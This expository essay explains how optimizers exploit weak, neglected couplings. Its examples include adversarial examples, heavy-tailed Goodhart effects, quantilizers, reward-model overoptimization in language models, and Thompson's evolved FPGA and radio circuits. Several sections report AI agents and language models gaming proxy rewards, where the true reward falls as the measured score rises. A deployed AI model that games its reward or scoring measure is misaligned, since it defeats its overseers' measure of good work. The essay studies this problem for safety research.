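In the two-subsystem example with positive couplings, an optimizer given the formula can find the joint optimum at once, but one that improves the design a step at a time will not. At the separate optimum, Y is typically about 100 above or below zero. Changing one choice in A loses 2 and gains at most 2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 from the couplings, so the optimizer rejects it. It rejects every other single change for the same reason.

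Larger steps within one subsystem do not help. With B fixed, a designer who reconsiders all 10,000 choices in A together will still leave every one at its preferred value. This changes only when B is about 10 percent out of balance, with 5,500 choices of one sign and 4,500 of the other. Y is then 1,000, and a change in A gains back the 2 that it loses. If coin tosses set the choices in B, fewer than one in 10^22 systems would have an imbalance that large.

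Suppose someone sets about 500 choices in B to +1, which lowers the score by about 1,000, to 19,000. Changing choices in A now raises the score, each change increases the gain from the next, and step-by-step improvement brings the score to 100,000. An optimizer that accepts only improvements will never reach this state, because it would first have to accept a loss of 5 percent.

Random sampling isn't much better. If a tester drew a million random states and kept the one with the highest coupling total, that total would be about 120 with positive couplings and 50 with random signs. The tester would see a difference, but wouldn't suspect from either number that one of the systems can reach 100,000.

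Watson and Pollack (2005), in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, studied the same difficulty in evolution. They point out that people often infer from sparse or weak links between modules that the modules hardly depend on one another, and that this doesn't follow. Their smallest example has four genes in two modules, AB and CD. Each gene is high (1) or low (0), and its probability of being high at the next step is the share of its incoming links that come from genes that are high now. A gene has four links from itself, four from its partner, and one from each gene in the other module. The stability of a module is the probability that neither of its genes changes:

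| State of AB | With CD = 00 | With CD = 01 | With CD = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 01 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The links within AB determine that its two genes should match, and the weaker links to CD determine whether both should be low or both high. Watson and Pollack measure this dependence by counting how many of a module's C possible states are best for some state of the rest of the system, a number they call C′. If C′ is 1, the module has the same best state whatever the rest of the system does. If C′ equals C, none of the module's states can be ruled out by looking at the module alone. They call anything between these limits *modular interdependency*. In the four-gene example, C is 4 and C′ is 2.

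By this measure, subsystem A in the example with positive couplings is extremely modular. Apart from exact ties, only three of its 2^10,000 states are ever best: the preferred values, all +1, and all −1. B's state determines which one is best. An optimizer that knew the three candidates for each subsystem would need to try only nine combinations.

To study evolution, Watson and Pollack used a fitness function with the same structure. The strings 0000 and 1111 score 12, and 0011 scores 8. Every string one change away from 0011 scores 6, so evolution by single mutations gets stuck at 0011. In larger versions the gaps between good states widen, and they report that no method based on mutation alone can be guaranteed to succeed in less than exponential time. Exchanging whole modules between lineages can succeed in polynomial time under certain assumptions, including that the population stays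 diverse enough to keep different versions of each module.

That remedy depends on the modules being good before they are combined. Both 00 and 11 are good versions of a module in Watson and Pollack's function, so separate lineages can preserve them. In the two-subsystem example, a design with A set to all +1 and B at its preferred values scores only about 10,000, half as much as the separate optimum. Selection would tend to eliminate this design before its version of A could be combined with a matching version of B. Blind selection, which keeps whatever scores well when tried, would probably fail here even if it could exchange whole modules. Model-based search, which predicts how designs will score before trying them, would succeed if its model included the couplings and it had enough compute for the search.

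### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples in machine learning are a familiar case of small changes that an optimizer makes agree. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains such inputs with the arithmetic at the start of this section. If a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight of average size m and adds up the results, an attacker who changes every value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size and the input is an image made of 150,528 numbers, the coordinated change moves the sum about 388 times as far as a typical random one.

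The attack also worked on neural networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's answer by altering pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. In another test, a network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on altered images reduced this to 17.9 percent. Training on images with random noise of the same size, added or subtracted at each pixel, gave almost no protection, leaving the error rate at 86.2 percent.

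The linear explanation is exact for linear classifiers, but it is now mostly of historical interest as an account of neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an input, and found that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

Two papers from 2025 trace adversarial vulnerability to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* found that superposition was enough to make a model vulnerable in artificial settings where the researchers controlled the overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* concluded from experiments on toy models and an image classifier that it is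 at least one of the causes. On this account, an attacker can change one feature by disturbing all the others that overlap with it. This explanation is closer to weak couplings than the original linear one, since a network can work well in ordinary use despite the interference.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list linearity among several proposed mechanisms but favour a geometric one. They measured the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". This set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the natural images of a class had about 20. Any image is therefore close to one that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust to attacks.

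Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained classifiers on the same images at several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as the number of input values rose. This result fits the comparison of √N and N, but it also fits other explanations, and the paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry and data or the design of the networks. The experiments do support the more general point that small changes chosen together can have effects that random changes of the same size cannot.

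### Effects that stay negligible at the optimum

A commenter on Garrabrant's essay *Optimization Amplifies* objected that optimization does not in itself make neglected exceptions important. They matter if they happen to be optimal solutions, or if someone can exploit a method that ignores them. Otherwise, a simplification can be false in theory and still safe to use. The commenter's example was rocket engineers leaving out gravitational waves. A simplification may fail only where other effects always dominate, only for decisions that people would reject anyway, or only outside the range that matters. An optimizer will then do well by relying on it, whether or not anyone has noticed that it is not strictly true.

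The two-subsystem example partly supports this objection. With random signs and a strength of 0.001, the couplings stay negligible at the optimum. Below a strength of 0.0001, they are negligible whatever their signs. Even if all 10,000 couplings on one choice acted in the same direction, their combined force would be less than 1, too little to outweigh that choice's own preference, so no search could find a better state than the separate optimum.

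An analyst can check for this kind of safety without knowing the signs by adding up the sizes of all the couplings on each choice and comparing the sum with the choice's own preference. At 0.001 the sum is 10 and the preference is 1, so the check fails. The analyst then has to find out how the signs fit together, and measuring the coupling total in typical states would not reveal that.

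## Rare large effects and how much selection finds them

A single weak coupling can matter as much as many small ones that push in the same direction, if its effect is tiny in almost every state and large in a few. An analyst who samples ordinary states will correctly measure a small average effect and a small variance. Whether a search reaches the large effects depends on how quickly effects become rarer as they grow, compared with how quickly scores inside the domain become rarer as they rise.

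### Two couplings with the same variance

Let each state's score be X + C, where X is the in-domain part and C is the coupling. X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and C is independent of X. We compare a normal C with a power-law C. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.0087, so either one accounts for less than 0.01 percent of the variance in the score.

If C is normal with a mean of 0, its share of the score stays small however strong the selection is. When two independent normal quantities with zero means add up to a known total, the expected share of each equals its share of the variance, whatever the total is. The coupling therefore contributes, on average, 0.0075 percent of the selected score, whether the optimizer picked the best of ten states or the best of a trillion. In a state that scores 6, C contributes about 0.0005.

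The power-law C has a *heavy tail*, which means that its extreme values die out slowly:

P(C > t) = (0.01/t)³, for t of 0.01 or more

One state in a thousand has C above 0.1, one in a million has C above 1, and one in a billion has C above 10. Among n candidates, the largest value is usually close to the level that one candidate in n exceeds. For C, setting (0.01/t)³ equal to 1/n gives that level as t = 0.01 × n^(1/3), which grows tenfold whenever n grows a thousandfold. The largest X grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n).

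| Candidates | Bits | Largest X | Largest C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 190 million | 27.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 7.0 | 100 |

The coupling overtakes the in-domain part at roughly 2 × 10⁸ candidates, or between 27 and 28 bits. The state with the largest X seldom has the largest C, so the winner usually has one or the other. An unusually large coupling decides the winner in about 1 percent of searches through a million states, half of searches through 100 million, and more than 99 percent of searches through a billion. Watching a thousand searches of a thousand states each would give an observer almost no reason to expect this.

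The crossover depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Making the power-law coupling ten times weaker raises it only to about 38 bits. But if C had an exponential tail and the same standard deviation of 0.0087, the crossover would be at tens of thousands of bits, far beyond any search that draws states at random.

A coupling can determine the result of a search even if its effects don't follow a power law. Suppose C is 10 in one state in 100 million and 0 in all the others, as might happen with a sprinkler that opens above some temperature. Its standard deviation is then only 0.001. A search through 100 million states has a 63 percent chance of including such a state, and if it does, it will almost certainly select that state. The coupling's influence at a given level of selection depends on how often C exceeds the best in-domain score that the search can find, which is hard to tell from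 the variance of C.

### When the in-domain part has a ceiling

Now suppose the domain caps X at 3, so every state that would have scored higher gets exactly 3. About one state in 740 reaches this ceiling. In a search through a million states, about 1,350 tie on X, and C determines which one wins.

This happens even if C is normal. The best of the million states scores about 3.03, and the best of a billion about 3.04. All of the extra gain comes from the coupling, because X is already at its ceiling. With the power-law C, the best of a million scores about 3.11, and the largest coupling alone equals the ceiling at about 27 million candidates, or 25 bits. A ceiling therefore makes the crossover happen slightly earlier when C has a heavy tail, and it gives a light-tailed coupling an influence it would otherwise never have.

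Something similar happens in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by rewarding its actions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized agents in small simulated worlds for a proxy reward that differed from the true one. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. In their explanation, the behaviours available to an agent form a solid with flat faces, and optimization pushes the agent in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the agent reaches a face, it can go no further that way, so it slides along the face, which may lower the true reward. Every quantity in these worlds has a limit, so the effect can occur without heavy tails.

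### Bounds on what selection can do

Selecting the best of n random draws can make a rare property at most n times as likely, whatever the scores are. Selection can return a state with the property only if at least one of the draws has it, and the chance of that is at most np, where p is the probability that a single draw has it. In the power-law example, the coupling C exceeds 5 in about 8 states per billion, so the best of a thousand draws has such a coupling with a probability of at most about 8 in a million.

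The bound is tight when the rare state also has the highest score. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for drawing n answers without replacement from a fixed pool of 256 and keeping the one with the highest score. Under this formula, the top-ranked answer in the pool is kept with probability n/256, which is exactly np.

This makes testing useful even when nobody knows the shape of the tail. If a tester draws m random states and finds no large coupling, p is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence. The chance that best-of-n returns a state with a large coupling is then below 3n/m. A clean test of a million states limits the risk from best-of-1,000 to 0.3 percent but gives no useful limit for best-of-a-million. These limits hold only if the tester draws from the same distribution as the optimizer and recognizes a large coupling when it occurs.

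The other bound applies to an optimizer that picks at random from the top fraction q of states. This raises the probability of any event by a factor of at most 1/q. *New paper* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, presents a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, for such an agent, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks one at random from the top fraction. Its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the original distribution if it uses the top 10 percent, and at most 100 times if it uses the top 1 percent.

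The proof is that a quantilizer drops all the actions below its threshold and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one, which multiplies each by no more than 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates this and examines when it leads to a useful guarantee. If the part of the outcome that the utility function leaves out has an upper limit, for instance because it can only be harmful, quantilizing has the best worst case of all strategies that choose from the same actions. But no quantilizer has a guarantee if the omitted part can be hugely beneficial as well as hugely harmful, because the two may cancel in the original distribution, and selection may keep the harm and drop the benefit.

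Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scoring rules. In all three, they achieved a higher true score than agents that maximized the flawed score. A quantilizer that used the top 1 percent of demonstrations did substantially better than simply imitating human players in one game, where the task was to make a simulated figure hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

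Repetition weakens these guarantees. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* adds that correlations between episodes can multiply the risk. An agent that picks from the top 10 percent at each of ten successive steps can make a particular ten-step plan up to 10 billion times more likely than it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this but requires sampling and scoring them.

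### Why guided search escapes the first bound

The np bound counts random draws. An optimizer with a model of the system can work out which features would produce a high score and build a state that has them, even if it could never have found that state by drawing at random. It may test only one candidate. If that candidate depends on a coupling with a probability of one in 10³⁰, the bound is no help, because n is the number of random draws needed to match the optimizer, not the number of candidates it tested.

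In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested how high a *reward model*, a network that predicts how much people will like a piece of text, could score a short text. They used the reward model's gradients to decide which words to change, rather than sampling texts. In eight hours on a single graphics processor, this search found texts that the language model Llama 2 would hardly ever produce. The highest-scoring one had a probability of about one in 10⁵⁸², so reaching it by sampling would take around 1,900 bits of selection.

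Its score was 2.2, higher than the language model's average of 0.3 for ordinary output, but not spectacular. Guided search can reach states of almost any rarity, but their rarity does not make them valuable, and the search targets a coupling only if its model includes that coupling.

The bound also doesn't apply to training in stages. A breeder might keep the better half of 1,000 designs, vary them to make 1,000 new ones, and repeat this for 40 generations. This tests only 40,000 designs, but each generation starts from the survivors of the last, so the 40 halvings multiply to a factor of about a trillion. As in the example with two subsystems, this fails if the intermediate designs score badly.

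Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw this difference when they applied both methods to language models. They measured how far each method moved a model from its starting point using the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the factor by which the model's outputs have become more likely. Best-of-n moves the model by ln n − (n−1)/n, so a thousandfold increase in n adds only about 7. Under reinforcement learning, where each step modifies the result of the previous one, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since a model can also change in ways that don't improve its score.

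### Theorems about goals and measurement errors

Mathematicians have studied sums like X + C closely, but mostly to learn what happens to a goal as selection on an imperfect measure of it becomes very strong. In their theorems, someone wants to maximize the goal but can see only the measure, which equals the goal plus an error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assume for most of their results that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normal, the measure remains useful even under very strong selection. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The measure and the goal stay positively correlated among the selected states until the selected fraction falls to roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). With ε = 0.0087, the value used above, reaching that fraction takes about 9,600 bits of selection.

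The results change when the goal is bounded, here between 0 and 1. If the error has an exponential tail, stronger selection improves the goal up to a point, then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, the goal first improves, then worsens, and eventually returns to its average without selection. The decline happens because the larger a power-law error must be to pass a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. States with a low goal need larger errors to pass, so they overshoot by more and end up with the highest measures.

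When the goal has a limit and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a fraction no smaller than ε. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal supports selecting no more narrowly than the top 14 percent. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the measure becomes nearly perfect under strong selection if the goal has the thicker tail, but the correlation eventually turns negative if the error does. In one of their examples where the error has the thicker tail, ε is 1/256 and the harm appears only at about 22 bits of selection, whereas their rule for a goal with a limit would put it at about 8.

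Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results under broader conditions, again assuming that the goal and the error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy enough and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, selecting for a very high measure leaves the expected goal where it started, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as selection strengthens.

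As a safeguard, developers often train language models with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. With a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its divergence stays close to zero. Suppose training raises the probability of an extreme output from one in a billion to one in a thousand. That output is now a million times more likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.02 bits, because KL divergence is an average and the output remains rare. A quantilizer can multiply the probability of any event by at most 1/q, so it would not allow this increase with any q above one in a million.

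These theorems depend heavily on the error being independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample with light tails. The goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A measured value of 6 or more is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre state with a large error than from an excellent state, so the strongest selection returns mediocre states.

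*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) does not assume that the goal and the error are independent. When the two are jointly normal, even if correlated, strong selection still raises the goal without limit as long as the goal varies more than the error. The paper also constructs a case in which an error with a lighter tail leads to a lower expected goal. The goal has an exponential distribution, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is close to its minimum of zero. When the measure is above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a higher b means a lighter tail. If m is 100 times η, the expected goal is about 0.0001 for b = 3 and 0.000001 for b = 4.

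The fraction of states that pass the threshold is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so in both cases the expected goal roughly equals the fraction selected. After 20 bits of selection, the expected goal is about one in a million, however heavy the tail. A lighter tail therefore lowers the expected goal more per unit of measured score, but not per bit of selection. The expected goal falls here because large errors are linked to low goal values.

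Heavy tails are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a different kind of condition, under which simple or random behaviour is safe but a very capable optimizer with a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They also show that limiting the optimizer's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

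### When the second term is a real coupling

None of these theorems is about couplings, but the mathematics carries over if the in-domain part X takes the place of the goal. The interpretation changes, because the couplings' contribution to the score is real. In the heavy-tailed case, the score keeps rising while X falls back toward its average. With the power-law C from above, the best of a billion states scores about 10 but does hardly better than a random state at the work people thought the task consisted of. None of the score is lost, but a high score no longer indicates good work inside the domain.

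Measuring the total score more accurately does not help either, because selection then finds the states with a large coupling more reliably. To prevent that, someone would have to measure X separately or forbid the effect.

Light tails also protect less than they seem to. A coupling that is 10 in one state in 100 million and 0 otherwise has an upper limit, so its tail is as light as can be, and the theorems correctly predict that X grows without limit under ever stronger selection. But among a trillion states, about 10,000 have the coupling, and the best of those scores around 13.7, compared with about 7 for the best of the rest. However many more states the optimizer draws, the winner will almost always have the coupling, because the bonus of 10 is larger than anything the optimizer could gain by searching the other states. The theorems therefore ensure progress on the goal, but keeping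 the optimizer within a boundary requires a different kind of protection.

Real couplings are probably rarely independent of X. Exploiting one may require giving up something inside the domain, as when the two subsystems with 10,000 choices each were moved off their preferred values. That lowers the net gain and delays the crossover. If the high-power or high-speed settings that raise X also strengthen the coupling, the net gain can instead be larger and the crossover earlier.

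### Measurements on reward models

The best-measured case of selection against an imperfect score comes from reward models. Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. Since human judgments are expensive, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the small models' scores and looked at what the gold model made of them. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

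- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises, reaches a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to searches with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

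They also concluded that the errors in the small model's score must have had some distribution or cause other than independent normal noise, because the gold score fell as selection increased. If the small model's score were simply the gold score plus such noise, the gold score could never fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

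Later measurements confirm that the problem exists, but suggest that its size depends on how the reward model is trained. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with up to 405 answers per question. Of the three, the standard model gave the answers it chose the highest scores, but the gold model scored those answers lowest. In a similar test, the gold score of answers chosen by the reward model in *APLOT* (2025) rose steadily over the whole range of answer counts tested. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) nevertheless cites a proof that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is large enough and the reward model's error stays fixed.

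The most thorough recent study is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best gold score that selection could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Raising the number of comparisons 500-fold, across the full range they tested, increases the square root of its logarithm by only 40 percent.

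Aouad and colleagues observe that selection in their data behaves like picking the largest of many independent normal values using noisy comparisons, so it looks light-tailed. But choosing among 8,192 answers amounts to only 13 bits of selection, and choosing among Gao and colleagues' 60,000 amounts to about 16. The power-law coupling at the start of this section takes over at 27 bits, so it would leave no visible trace in these experiments.

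### Evidence about the tails of real effects

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward models by scoring 30,000 sequences of random words with two models, and 16,000 texts written by a language model with one of them. Most of the results looked close to normal, but one model's scores for random words were ambiguous, with an outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail. This is good evidence against tails heavy enough to show up in tens of thousands of samples. However, in 30,000 draws of X + C with the power-law C, the largest coupling would typically be about 0.3, while the scores would range from −4 to 4. Statistical tests on the total would have little chance of detecting it.

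The evidence is even thinner for effects that cross the boundary of a task. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that heavy tails are common in economics, networks and word frequencies, and Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns, but none of these examples is a measured coupling between a task and its surroundings. Majka and El-Mhamdi list the study of tails in real applications as future work.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect, plausibly, that feedback between a system and its environment produces heavy tails. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions gradually shift what its user wants, then selected the best of 100,000 settings using a measure that underestimated this shift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The winning setting scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal, where another setting would have scored 56,539. They do not regard such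 a simple model as compelling evidence, but in it the algorithm's neglected effect on the user is harmless at most settings and determines the result at the selected one.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot describe the gap between what they want and what they optimize, so they should treat the worst case, in which more optimization works against the goal, as plausibly the default. They also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where this starts to happen. The examples above support this second claim when only samples are available, because that point depends on a part of the tail that the samples do not reach. The claim about the default is harder to accept, because not knowing the shape of a tail is no evidence that it is heavy, and the reward models that researchers have measured mostly look light-tailed.

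Knowing the mechanism behind a coupling can show how large it can get, even when samples cannot. No real coupling follows a power law forever, because energy, money and bandwidth are finite. If a fuse keeps the power-law coupling C below 1, C can never overtake an unbounded X, and an engineer can read the fuse's rating without testing any states. In the example, C has to reach about 5.7 to overtake X, which is 570 times C's smallest value and more than 600 times its standard deviation. Many physical effects cannot vary that much, but those that pass through an amplifier, a threshold or software often can.

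## Evolved circuits and disturbed memory chips

Computer chip designers use a model that leaves out most of the physics, in which a logic gate outputs either 0 or 1 and affects another gate only if a wire connects the two. They keep the model accurate by following rules, such as giving every gate time to settle before its inputs change again. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a search procedure to design a circuit on a real chip without those rules.

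### An evolved tone detector

The chip was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes using a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which takes 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

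The task is trivial for a circuit with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond. One cycle of the faster tone lasts 100 microseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

Thompson searched the configurations with a *genetic algorithm*, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits each. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the chip, fed the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with an average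 of 2.7 mutations each. This was blind selection, because the score did not depend on how a circuit worked.

The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, mostly because each test took five seconds. That comes to about 250,000 tests, out of some 10^542 possible configurations. Keeping the best of 250,000 random configurations would amount to only 18 bits of selection, and the best of the first 50 had no ability at the task whatever. The improvement came in stages:

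| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady for 1 kHz, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches for 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | No visible errors |

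In earlier runs, which failed, Thompson scored a circuit only by whether its output was above or below the voltage that separates 0 from 1. This scoring gave no credit for very small improvements.

Some of the waveforms produced during evolution would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A cell's transistors normally switch fully on or off, but in feedback loops without a clock they can take any voltage in between, and the score did not penalize this. Selection acted on the physical chip, which can do much more than the digital description covers.

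### Cells with no wired path to the output

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced every wired path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on these paths. A program then *clamped* randomly chosen cells one at a time, holding each cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. If this made the circuit worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. The functional part that remained had only 32 cells.

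Thompson found that clamping some cells harmed the circuit even though, according to the circuit diagram, they had no wired path through which to affect its output. Clamping one of them, near the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely, although no neighbouring cell used its result. Two active signals passed through that cell on their way elsewhere, so it was at least physically close to something that mattered. Thompson guessed that these cells interacted with components right beside them, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

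The unconnected cells in the top left corner mattered much less. Clamping one of them caused a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. The loss was often too small for the automatic test to detect, so Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the errors it missed. But once the program had clamped all of these cells, the damage was quite noticeable. A tester who checks couplings one at a time can easily dismiss each of them and miss their combined effect.

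These couplings were only part of the solution. It is harder to explain how a circuit of such fast cells could measure a tenth of a millisecond. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, that changed the delays of internal signals according to the input frequency. Later tests showed that within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit settles into a fixed state with no detectable activity. Yet when the input drops again, however long afterwards, the circuit takes only 200 nanoseconds to produce the right output for the length of the pulse. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this. The unconnected cells lie along the paths of signals whose exact delays are critical, so they probably fine-tune a mechanism elsewhere.

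The digital description fails most clearly at the point in the run when a circuit first responded to frequency. That circuit has the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations changed details that do not appear in the diagram, such as which signal arrived at an input that the cell ignored.

So blind selection can use physical effects that nobody modelled, including couplings between unconnected parts. It is less clear whether it had to use them. Thompson considers it reasonable to claim that the circuit takes up much less silicon than a human designer would need, but concedes that a genius might do better. Thompson did not report a matching run confined to conventional digital designs, which would have helped to settle the question. Of the five premises, the experiment supports the claims that some high-scoring states depend on neglected effects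 and that an optimizer can find them with a feasible amount of search. It doesn't establish that those states score higher than every state that doesn't depend on such effects.

### Heat and a change of place

During the run, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31 °C. In that range the final circuit worked perfectly and with some margin, since its output was steady for any frequency below 1.6 kHz or above 4.5 kHz. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Each change shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and the output for one of the two tones began to flicker. Conventional circuits tolerate such changes because their designers leave margins for them, but the evolved circuit was selected only for its performance under the test conditions.

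Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 percent of its score, but another came within 0.1 percent of perfect there. Another 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing at five seconds a test, restored perfect performance. Moving the new population back to the old region again made the fittest circuit worse, while another worked perfectly. The original circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

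The dependence on one piece of silicon was therefore real but limited, since most of the design carried over to the new region and the population still contained variants that suited it. Thompson proposed to remove this dependence by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that work on all of them. This would remove couplings peculiar to one chip, but the optimizer could still use any that all chips of that type share.

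### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell (2002) report a more extreme case. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect components in any arrangement through electronic switches. A genetic algorithm had to produce a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, without any capacitors, which are expensive to put on a chip. Random networks of transistors rarely oscillate, so to get the search started, Layzell also rewarded the strength of the output signal, even when it was only noise.

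Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Layzell found that some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They were picking up and amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the extremely high input impedance that such a receiver needs. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

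A faulty score explains part of this. The radio signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to be scored as oscillation, although the experiment was not meant to produce an amplifier. A longer test would probably have eliminated these circuits, whereas Thompson's tone detector did what he had asked for. But the score explains only why a radio was accepted, not how the signals could influence the result. They could do so because they were present in the room and the circuit could amplify them, and no circuit diagram of the board would have included them.

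The oscillators that did work also depended on their surroundings. When the experimenters swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by up to 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. Some circuits from earlier experiments worked only while the oscilloscope used to observe them was plugged in, because current was leaking to ground through it. The experimenters confirmed this explanation by adding a matching resistance to a simulation, which made the simulated circuit work too.

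Other oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the mains supply was extensively filtered. Reloading the circuit made it work whether the iron was on or off, so the oscillators didn't need the iron. They seem to have needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the computer set the switches in a particular order. A tiny disturbance in the supply was enough to upset the oscillation.

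Bird and Layzell conclude that unconstrained evolution on real hardware can potentially exploit any physical characteristic that influences a circuit's behaviour. To do so, selection also has to reach the effect through a series of improvements. They also argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify in advance how the environment can affect the device, so a search inside the simulation can only use those effects. If the simulation neglects weak couplings, the search cannot exploit them.

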